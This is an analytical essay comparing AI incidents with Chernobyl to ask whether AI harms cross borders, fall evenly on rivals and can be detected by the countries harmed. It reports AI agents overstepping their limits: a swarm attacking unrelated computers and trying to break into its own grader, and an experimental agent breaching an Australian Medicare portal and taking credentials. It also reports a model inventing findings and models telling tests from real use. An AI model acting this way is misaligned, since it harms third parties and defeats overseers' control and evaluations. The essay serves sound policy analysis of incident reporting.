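1. Does harm from AI cross borders, and does it fall on rivals alike? Wilkinson and colleagues put their hopes in a crisis that hits every major power. If most of the harm stays at home, or lands on third countries, the rivals have less reason to bargain with each other.
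2. Can the harmed country see the harm for itself? Afina and Lewis doubt that software leaves the kind of trace that nuclear material does, while Wagman and Yang want governments to create warning systems that would do the work of Sweden's radiation monitors.
3. Can anyone trace the harm to its source, and does somebody then answer for it? Klyman and Piliero would hold states responsible for their companies, but open-weight models and disputed causes could leave nobody to hold responsible.
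4. Do rivals respond to harm with cooperation or with blame? Chernobyl produced some of each. The Chatham House paper predicts cooperation only under favourable conditions, and the desire for an advantage gives both sides a motive to exploit the other's accident instead.

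## Do AI harms cross borders, and do they fall on rivals alike?

Whether harm from an AI system crosses borders is a separate question from whether it threatens the country that built the system and that country's rival about equally. Chernobyl's caesium crossed borders, but most of it fell on the Soviet Union itself. Harm from AI could fall quite differently. For example, espionage hurts only its victims, while an engineered disease could spread back to the country where it started.

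In the example of countries A and B, an accident did 50 of damage in each country. Suppose instead that an accident does all 100 of its damage in the other country. Each country's precautions then cost it 10 and save it nothing, but save the other country 15. If both take precautions, each is still 5 better off, but the gain from cheating rises from 2.5 to 10. So rivals can gain from an agreement even if their own accidents do no damage at home, as long as each country's accidents can harm the other.

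AI built in one country can harm another in at least four ways. A developer's own system may act abroad, a third party may misuse a model that the developer hosts, anyone can run an open-weight model, and people may lose control of a system. Experts from about thirty countries wrote the main survey of the evidence, the International AI Safety Report 2026, under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It appeared in February, before that summer's incidents, so some of its more reassuring findings are probably out of date.

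### A developer's own system

In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked other computers without being asked to. People call this the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, after the developer and a platform where programmers share AI models. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the targets were unrelated to the task, agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to break into the system that graded its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei adds that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

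He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be much worse than anything yet observed, and the forecast is one executive's judgement, not a test result. If he is right, the harm would cross borders immediately and hit the developer's own country as well as others.

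Of the four routes, this one is the most like a reactor accident. The developer trained the agents, ran them and could switch them off, so its home country is the natural source. But while a reactor stands in the country that regulates it, an AI company can rent a data centre abroad. Amodei asked Washington to restrict such remote access for Chinese firms. If a Chinese company's model caused an accident while running on computers in a third country, either country could be considered the source.

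### Misuse of a hosted model

Most leading American models run on computers that their developers control, and customers use them over the internet. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how one group of customers misused the company's model Claude. Anthropic says it detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days establishing its extent. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and they got into a handful. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

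The company attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people had intervened at perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

Several parts of this account are open to dispute. Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention", yet people chose the targets and approved the major steps. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results. A day after publication, the company corrected its claim that the attack made thousands of requests per second; it had made thousands of requests, often several per second. Outside security specialists questioned how independently the AI had worked. The report names no victims and includes no technical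 evidence that others could use to check the attribution. Anthropic also campaigns for tighter controls on China's access to chips, so it is not a neutral source, although it had little to gain from admitting that spies had used its product.

The Safety Report is more cautious about what AI could do at the time. TechInformed quotes its finding that fully "autonomous attacks remain limited", because AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people. In research settings, agents lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors. This finding is compatible with the Claude case if one reads that case as heavy automation under human direction, but it is harder to reconcile with the 2026 swarm.

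It is unclear which country counts as the source when the model is American and the attackers are allegedly Chinese. The United States could reduce the danger by making its companies watch their customers more closely, and China could do so by ending the espionage. Neither measure closely resembles repairing a reactor. If Anthropic's attribution is right, the harm crossed borders, but the Chinese state gained from it and had no interest in preventing it.

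Criminal misuse of AI threatens rivals more evenly. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attacker needs. Rivals sometimes work together against criminals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites Chinese–American agreements to combat money laundering through cryptocurrency.

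### Open-weight models

A developer that hosts its model can at least close an account, but it has no such control over an open-weight model. Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026) summarises the Safety Report's concern that nobody can recall open-weight models after release.

Open-weight models have already spread widely. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, cites Hugging Face figures that put Chinese models at 41 per cent of downloads on the platform, more than American ones. Other developers have built more than 113,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen series alone. If someone in Brazil used one of those to attack a Canadian hospital, China would be the source only in the sense that the original model came from there. The person who modified it might live in yet another country.

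The harm most like fallout would be a disease designed with AI. According to the report figures given in BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23 per cent of the best-performing specialised biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those are fully open-source. That makes about one in seven of the best tools both dangerous and freely available. Only 3 per cent of 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. This harm is still a forecast, and the report says that the practical difficulty of making a biological weapon may still hold people back, though it is hard to judge by how much.

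If someone used an openly released AI tool to spread a contagious disease, the disease could reach the country that released the tool. That country's own citizens can also download the tool as easily as foreigners can. Open release therefore exposes the maker and its rival to much the same danger, but makes it less clear who the source is.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that a system pursues aims its operators did not set and that they can no longer stop or correct it. The Safety Report judged that current systems lacked the abilities for full loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss before release. The swarm incident was a partial case, since the agents pursued targets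 nobody had given them but did little damage.

The source of the harm is, at least at first, the country where the developer works. A system that copied itself onto computers elsewhere would soon have no single location. The developer's government would still matter most for prevention, because only that government can regulate the laboratory before anything goes wrong.

If an uncontrolled AI system killed or permanently disempowered humanity, the harm would fall on rivals alike. Less extreme harms may be uneven. A botnet, for example, would do the most damage in countries that depend heavily on the internet. These include both the United States and China, but nobody can say in advance which would lose more.

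### The prize for going ahead alone

Countries also weigh shared danger against their desire for a lead. The table returns to the example with damage of 50 in each country. It sets *r* at 10, where *r* is the prize a country loses to its rival if it takes precautions alone.

| | B takes precautions | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes precautions** | A +5, B +5 | A −12.5, B +17.5 |
| **A does nothing** | A +17.5, B −12.5 | A 0, B 0 |

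Each country still gains 5 from joint caution, but the temptation to cheat has risen from 2.5 to 12.5. A country that is careful alone now loses 12.5 instead of 2.5. Even a government with no wish to get ahead might therefore refuse to go first for fear of being left behind.

This assumes a one-time prize, but Thiessen (2026) argues in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column, that the winner's lead could be permanent. When the Soviet Union built more missiles, the United States could catch up by speeding up production. But better AI helps to build better AI, so a country that falls behind might never recover. Thiessen takes the point from Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, a defence company that develops AI-driven weapons and so has an interest in the race.

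Suppose a lead is permanently worth *r* a year, and the other country responds to cheating by dropping its own precautions. Cheating then brings 7.5 + *r*/(1 − δ), where δ again measures how much next year counts today, while keeping the agreement brings 5/(1 − δ). The agreement holds only if δ is at least (2.5 + *r*)/7.5, which reaches 1 when *r* is 5. If a permanent lead is worth more than 5 a year, the threat of losing the agreement cannot deter cheating, however patient the governments are.

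Civilian reactors offered little advantage of this kind. A government that neglected safety saved money and kept its electricity flowing, but gained almost no leverage over its rivals. If it closed a reactor for repairs, it lost some electricity, which a neighbour might sell it instead. No country could use the electricity from its reactors to build new ones so fast that others never caught up. The weapons plants at Kyshtym and Windscale did offer such an advantage, and the accidents there did not lead to a safety agreement.

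Helping with reactor safety was also less risky for the helper, because Western engineers could repair an old Soviet-designed reactor without making Russia much stronger. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some AI safety techniques also improve a model's performance. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. A leading country may therefore fear that joint safety research will help its rival catch up. Bucknall and colleagues think verification methods and shared protocols may be safer subjects for cooperation. They also cite the November 2024 agreement in which the American and Chinese presidents committed to keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Presumably both sides gave up little by agreeing, since neither saw much advantage in handing that decision to a machine.

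### The slowdowns of September 2026

In September 2026 the leading American developers had to decide how cautious they could be while others kept going. On 11 September, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories. OpenAI had already paused some development. Amodei published his essay the next day and gave two reasons for slowing down: the swarm incident, and AI's growing ability to build its own successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about that summer.

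Pressure also came from inside the industry. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon had quit Anthropic and left the AI field a few days earlier, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the American government.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step only. Altman said that OpenAI would match that commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario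 Amodei's call to slow down*). He accepted that shifting focus to safety would involve a sacrifice but thought it worthwhile, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

So the companies endorsed a slowdown, but their unconditional promise was to admit evaluators. One would expect this from the table, since admitting evaluators does little to reduce a company's lead, whereas slowing down alone could reduce it a great deal. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also wanted relief from American antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree among themselves. Companies in one country can at least ask their government to permit and enforce such a deal, but the United States and China have no higher government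 to do this for them.

Amodei paired his proposed slowdown with measures to hold China back. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". In the terms of the example, withholding chips makes a careful America less likely to lose the prize, but it offers China nothing comparable, because China would be agreeing to go slowly while staying behind. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry saw the essay as evidence of a pursuit of "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation eventually while openly trying to widen the American lead. The complaint is partly fair, because the gain of 5 each in the table assumes that the two countries are in equal positions.

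A more cynical explanation is that the companies were acting in their commercial interest. Global Times noted that the essay appeared the day after news that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion. It also noted that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, accused the companies of seeking rules that would protect them from competitors. The companies' motives are not clear from the events of September, because a company that feared both an accident and its competitors would probably have acted the same way.

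The United States may also gain less from racing than Amodei and Thiessen assume. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argues that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the research, that computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments, so a slowdown might not set the United States back much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules people actually propose would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 per cent.

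These arguments concern how much of a lead caution would use up, not how much a lead is worth. The companies and politicians value a lead highly. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that having one by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous". *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) describes members of Congress who are similarly anxious about losing ground. If a lead is worth that much, even a small chance of losing it could make a government hesitate.

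### If the danger is extinction

People who fear that AI could kill everyone think the AI race has no real prize, because nobody would be left to enjoy it. In *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts told CBS News that the race risked driving all of humanity "off a cliff". Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances, there is little reason to assume that the country that built it will still control it.

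The example supports them up to a point. A country that cheats saves 10 on precautions and gains the prize of 10, but it loses the protection the precautions would have given it at home, worth 0.15 times the damage an accident would do there. If that damage is 50, the country gains 12.5 overall by cheating. The gain disappears once the damage reaches about 133, and above that level each country takes precautions whatever the other does. A large enough and certain enough danger would therefore make rivals careful without a treaty.

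But governments act on the damage they expect, and they may doubt the warning. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of damage to a country. A government that thinks the warning has a 10 per cent chance of being true expects 100 units of damage and still prefers to cheat. If it puts the chance at 15 per cent, it expects 150 and takes precautions. Two governments could agree that extinction would be equally bad for both and still behave differently because one thinks it less likely.

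Because extinction can happen only once, A's precautions are also worth less to A if B might cause the catastrophe anyway. If B has a 0.20 chance of causing it, A's precautions are worth a fifth less than if B posed no risk. If B is almost certain to cause it, they are worth almost nothing. A government in that position could believe every warning and still see no point in stopping alone, but it would have an excellent reason to want an agreement.

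In practice, doubt seems to be the larger obstacle. Shortly before the two presidents met, Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that both seemed uninterested in a slowdown and perhaps hostile to it. Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also suggested that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Amodei had once expected the same, saying in an interview with ChinaTalk that it would be rational for both countries to keep pushing ahead "absent very strong evidence of danger". By September 2026, he believed such evidence existed.

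Governments could reasonably reply that the swarm had hurt nobody and that, only months earlier, the Safety Report had found no system capable of a full loss of control. They also have a motive to find the evidence weak, because they hope to beat their rivals with the technology they would have to slow down.

### What evidence would settle it

Incident records would show how much of the harm from AI crosses borders if they listed where the victims were as well as which company's system had failed. Whether the danger runs in both directions also depends on Chinese developers. If a Chinese laboratory had an incident like OpenAI's, with American victims, it would be much harder for either government to treat the safety of the other country's AI as none of its concern.

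The size of the prize should become clearer if American companies slow down. Thiessen's argument implies that Chinese models would then pull ahead and stay ahead, while Parrack's implies that the gap would hardly change. There is already some evidence against the claim that a country can never catch up. Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind the leaders for years, although compounding progress should have widened the gap. Anthropic says they have done this by evading chip controls and training their models on the output of American ones. If so, stricter enforcement would widen the gap, which would suggest that the prize is real.

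Evidence that a danger is shared will change little unless governments accept it. Joint tests would help, especially if American and Chinese evaluators could reproduce the same dangerous behaviour in models from both countries. Official statements are weaker evidence that a government believes in the danger, since it can call for caution in the hope that only its rival will listen. A government would show its belief more clearly by restricting its own laboratories, including military ones, before its rival had agreed to do the same.

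## Can the harmed country see the harm for itself?

In April 1986 other countries could measure the fallout from the Soviet reactor, so they did not need Moscow to tell them there had been an accident. Forty years later, an American AI system entered a restricted part of an Australian government website, and the government learned of it only because the developer sent an email. The danger was far smaller than in 1986, but the case shows that a country unable to detect harm from AI may depend on the developer to report it.

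### The alarm at Forsmark

At about 7 a.m. on 28 April 1986, Cliff Robinson, a chemist at the Forsmark nuclear plant on Sweden's Baltic coast, set off a radiation alarm on his way back from breakfast. He had not been anywhere in the plant where he could have picked up contamination. A queue soon formed at the monitor because other workers were setting it off too. Robinson took one of their shoes to the laboratory, put it under a detector and found radioactive substances that Forsmark did not normally produce. He wondered whether someone had exploded an atomic bomb. The managers sent most of the staff away because a leak at Forsmark still seemed the most likely explanation. Rain had washed the radioactive material onto the ground outside, and people had walked it in.

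Forsmark is about 1,100 km from Chernobyl. A Finnish military station at Kajaani had detected the fallout earlier, measuring a rise in radiation on the evening of 27 April, but Finland did not tell the public until the next day. On the morning of the 28th, a station at Mikołajki in north-east Poland measured air about half a million times more radioactive than the day before. Moscow had not warned Poland, its ally, and Zbigniew Jaworowski, a radiation scientist who helped plan the Polish response, recalled that he and his colleagues learned the cause that evening from the BBC.

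Once Swedish scientists suspected a Soviet source, Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked Soviet authorities whether anything had happened. Officials at several agencies replied they knew of no accident. At about nine that evening, Soviet television read out a TASS statement that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, that those affected were receiving help and that the government had set up a commission. The statement did not mention radiation abroad. TASS soon followed with an item about accidents at American plants.

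The explosion happened at 1.23 a.m. Moscow time on 26 April. The alarm at Forsmark came about 55 hours after the explosion, and the Soviet admission about 68 hours after it. Moscow gained less than a day by denying the accident on the 28th.

Measurements abroad showed that a reactor had released a lot of radioactive material, but not what was happening at the plant. On 29 April the American news agency UPI reported that 2,000 people might have died, when the true number at that point was two. Foreign governments needed the Soviet Union to explain the accident, which is why the Early Notification Convention calls for so many details about the plant and the release. Soviet citizens knew even less. In Kiev, roughly 100 km from the reactor, the authorities went ahead with the May Day parade.

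### Instruments built for another danger

Nobody can see, smell or feel radiation at the levels that reached Western Europe, but it is easy to measure because each decay gives off enough energy for a machine to register. In a Geiger counter, the radiation knocks electrons off the atoms of a gas and produces a pulse of current. Laboratories use more precise germanium detectors, which also measure the energy of each gamma ray and so identify the substance it came from. Caesium-137, for example, produces gamma rays of 662 kiloelectronvolts, and iodine-131 produces mostly 364-kiloelectronvolt rays.

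These methods can detect tiny amounts of radioactive material. One gram of caesium-137 undergoes about 3.2 trillion decays a second. Land is usually classed as contaminated at 37 kBq (37,000 decays a second) per square metre, which is about 12 billionths of a gram of caesium-137. All the caesium-137 that escaped from Chernobyl weighed about 26 kg. A chemical spread that thinly over a continent might well have gone unnoticed.

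The monitoring networks of 1986 were largely a by-product of the arms race. From the 1950s, governments in both blocs had filtered the air and measured background radiation to track fallout from weapons tests and prepare for nuclear war. The superpowers moved their tests underground after the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and China carried out the last atmospheric test in 1980, but many stations kept running. The monitor that stopped Robinson was meant to detect contamination leaving Forsmark's own reactors. Nobody had built either kind of instrument to detect an accident at a foreign power plant.

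After Chernobyl, Britain and West Germany installed automatic networks to detect fallout, and in 1987 the European Community set up a system for exchanging readings quickly. The Government of Canada's *Previous nuclear incidents and accidents* (2019) reports that cross-border contamination also led international organisations to hold joint emergency exercises, such as the Nuclear Energy Agency's INEX series.

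### Milk, spinach and sheep

Most Europeans experienced the fallout as warnings about food. On 2 May Italy banned the sale of leafy vegetables for two weeks and told shops not to sell fresh milk for pregnant women or children under ten. The European Community suspended imports of many fresh foods from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe until the end of the month. It then limited caesium in imported food to 370 Bq per kilogram for milk and baby food, and 600 for everything else.

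People could see the radiation readings, but governments disagreed about what they meant. West Germany's federal advisers considered milk safe up to 500 Bq of iodine-131 per litre, while the state of Hesse set its limit at 20. Norway adopted a general limit of 600 Bq of caesium per kilogram but allowed 6,000 in reindeer meat, because Sami herders could not have sold their animals otherwise.

On 6 May the French agriculture ministry announced that distance had completely spared the country from the fallout. This was untrue, and hard to maintain while Germans across the Rhine were throwing away their spinach. Within days, French officials had to publish readings that contradicted the ministry. Independent measurement thus showed that a Western government's reassurances were false, as it had with Moscow's, although this took longer.

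The British controls lasted longest. Heavy rain in early May had left caesium on the hills of Cumbria, north Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland, where sheep grazed. On 20 June the government stopped farmers in parts of Cumbria and north Wales from moving or slaughtering their sheep, and expected to lift the ban within weeks. Instead the controls grew to cover about 9,800 farms and more than four million sheep across the United Kingdom. Inspectors held a detector against each sheep and put a paint mark on any that exceeded the limit of 1,000 Bq per kilogram of meat. Marked sheep could not enter the food chain.

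The ministry had expected the caesium to bind to clay in the soil, as it does in lowland fields, but upland peat contains little clay, so the grass kept taking up the caesium. The last controls, on 334 farms in north Wales and eight in Cumbria, ended on 1 June 2012. By then, about 55 per cent of the original caesium-137 had not decayed.

### Cancers that nobody can point to

The main estimate of how many people in Europe will become ill because of Chernobyl comes from *Estimates of the cancer burden in Europe from radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl accident* (2006), by Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues. They calculated the number rather than counting patients, first estimating radiation doses in 40 countries from measurements of fallout on the ground and in food. They combined these doses with the size, age and normal cancer rates of each population, then applied risk models based largely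 on survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, who had received much higher doses, often all at once. The models assume that a small dose carries a proportionally small risk.

| Period | Thyroid cancers | Other cancers, except non-melanoma skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| From the accident to about 2005 | About 1,000 | About 4,000 |
| From the accident to 2065 | 16,000 (range 3,400 to 72,000) | 25,000 (range 11,000 to 59,000) |

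The ranges are 95 per cent uncertainty intervals, and the upper end for thyroid cancer is about twenty times the lower end. Cardis and colleagues expected about two thirds of the thyroid cancers, and at least half of the other cancers, to occur in Belarus, Ukraine and the most contaminated parts of Russia.

The cancer cases from Chernobyl up to 2005 were about 0.01 per cent of all cancers in Europe over those years. If a country expects a million cancers in some period, the actual number could easily be 1,000 higher or lower by chance alone (the square root of a million), whereas an extra 0.01 per cent is only 100 cases. Changes in smoking, screening and life expectancy have much larger effects. Cardis and colleagues searched cancer statistics for a rise they could clearly attribute to the accident, and found one only for thyroid cancer in the most contaminated regions. They thought it unlikely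 that the rest would ever be detectable in national statistics.

Children rarely get thyroid cancer, so a rise in cases was easier to notice. In 1992 doctors in Belarus reported in *Nature* that cases among children had risen from about four a year in the late 1980s to 55 in 1991. Some foreign specialists doubted the report at first because they expected such cancers to take longer to develop and knew that more screening finds more cases. UNSCEAR later counted more than 6,000 cases by 2005, 15 of them fatal, among people who had been under 18 at the time of the accident in Belarus, Ukraine and the most affected parts of Russia. It attributed a substantial share of the cases to radioactive iodine.

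None of this could have influenced the treaties of 1986. Governments were reacting to measured exposure and to the illness they feared it would cause, since no disease had been observed outside the Soviet Union. A reaction to exposure can be out of proportion. In Greece, where the average dose was below 1 mSv in the first year, Trichopoulos and colleagues estimated in the *British Medical Journal* in 1987 that women had ended about 2,500 pregnancies they would otherwise have wanted. But the illness still has not appeared in the statistics of countries outside the former Soviet Union, so a government that waited for it would not have acted.

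Some AI harms could be as hard to see as these cancers. If AI makes fraud slightly more common everywhere, victims will know they were cheated, but few could say whether it would have happened without AI. A computer intrusion should be easier to see, because it happens at a particular time on a particular machine.

### A research agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model, not intended for release, without the full safeguards of its public products. One of its tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes the company's explanation that it had trouble finding the figures and took unauthorised actions. It got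 into a restricted part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with totals for health spending and drug subsidies under Medicare, the national health insurance system. There it retrieved internal files, credentials and statistics, and wrote files of its own.

Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, did not notice. OpenAI noticed only when the Hugging Face incident in July led it to review its earlier training and testing.

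Much of what followed is on record because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence, and the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline. The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, after failing to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI's security staff had documented the incident by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, they emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. They described the weakness and offered to brief the agency and send supporting evidence.

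Staff checked that inbox once a day and did not see the message until the afternoon of the 11th, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for national cybersecurity, the same day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's reporting. The agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the company offered a briefing.

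The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Government staff then worried that the company would announce it before they were ready. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced it on 24 September, Australian time, after telephoning Sam Altman. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), he said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had notified the government in an unacceptable way. Katy Gallagher, the government services minister, said officials had not been confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing that week.

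### Points in dispute

The most important discrepancy concerns credentials, the passwords or keys that let someone into a system. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed any, but its public statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned more in between. A government that relied on the email would have underestimated the breach, and it had no independent finding to check the email against.

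Nobody has reported that the model accessed anyone's medical records. OpenAI says its review found no evidence of this, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive". Both statements rely at least partly on OpenAI's own records.

The number of websites also changed. OpenAI's statement discussed four, including those of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company thought the fourth case, at the Institute of Health and Welfare, did not meet its standard for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". By a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five websites.

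Even the date differs between accounts. OpenAI gives 18 June, when it was already 19 June in Australia, while the ABC News report gives 18 July, probably by mistake.

OpenAI and its critics disagree most about the month between 12 August and 10 September. The company said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give Australia a full account. Bot Mutiny notes that Marles met Altman earlier in September and later said that Altman had not mentioned the matter. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and called the episode "a new kind of cyber incident". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said at the hearing that the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The negotiators of the 1986 Early Notification Convention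 had reached the same conclusion, and the convention does not allow a state to withhold notice because its investigation is unfinished.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the hearing that his company would have notified the government within days. He also said it had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, and in July it had revealed that its own agents had compromised at least three organisations, which it has not named.

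### Three days and twelve weeks

| | Chernobyl, 1986 | Medicare portal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The source knows | Within hours | By day 54 |
| A harmed country detects it unaided | About 55 hours | Never, as far as anyone has shown |
| The source discloses it | About 68 hours, by a public statement | Day 83, by email |
| The head of government's office knows | The same day in Sweden | Day 92 |
| The public knows | About 68 hours | Day 97 |

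OpenAI took 83 days to disclose what had happened, about thirty times as long as the Soviet Union. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI in one respect, because Soviet officials knew almost at once that a reactor had exploded and chose to keep quiet, whereas OpenAI apparently did not know what its model had done for as many as 54 of the 83 days. It then kept the information to itself for at least 29 days. Australia was responsible for the further nine days the news took to reach the top of its government.

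Delay also did less harm in 2026. If Europeans had waited 83 days to hear about Chernobyl, the iodine-131 would have decayed to less than a thousandth of its original amount, and children would already have drunk the contaminated milk. In Australia, the main danger was that a criminal or a foreign spy could also have used the weakness while it remained unfixed.

Whether Australia could have detected the breach itself matters more than how long the company took to disclose it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Albanese's inquiry is also examining why Australian security agencies missed it. In April 1986, by contrast, the Soviet government would have had to explain the radiation readings in other countries even if it had announced nothing.

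Part of the difference is scale. Chernobyl's cloud passed over thousands of instruments, and only one had to detect it. Suppose each organisation that an AI agent breaks into has a 5 per cent chance of noticing. A single victim will probably miss the break-in, but if there are 100 victims and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one notices is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, but 100 victims is realistic, since OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents of this kind.

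Something similar happened in 2026, when Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems five days before OpenAI confirmed its part in it. The review that followed uncovered the Australian breach. One alert victim therefore exposed the harm to others, but only because OpenAI had kept its records and decided to search them. Poland could learn directly from a Swedish radiation reading because both countries were under the same cloud. But an intrusion into one company's computers isn't evidence of a breach in a government portal on the other side of the world unless someone can show that the same AI system accessed both.

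### What developers must report

The law leaves most of this to the developer. The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

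A code of practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report. They run from the time the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

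Companies must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The law defines these as models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

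SB 53 sets a high threshold for what counts as an incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A third kind of incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk", one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. The fourth, which requires no victims, is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

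| | Early Notification Convention | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The state where the accident happened | The developer | The developer |
| Threshold | Possible radiological significance for another state | Serious harm, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Mostly death, injury or the risk of catastrophe |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
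| Must affected foreign governments be told? | Yes | Only within the EU | No express duty |

The Medicare breach does not seem to meet California's threshold, since it hurt nobody and there is no sign that the model deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. It might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code, though it is doubtful whether the code covers an unreleased model that affected only a country outside the EU. If the code's five-day deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August at the latest, more than three weeks before it did. But that report would have gone to the EU, and neither set of rules would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government.

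Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome this. Such a law could give the harmed country a right to hear directly from a foreign company, which matters more than the exact deadline. But all these deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that never reviews what its agents have done has nothing to report.

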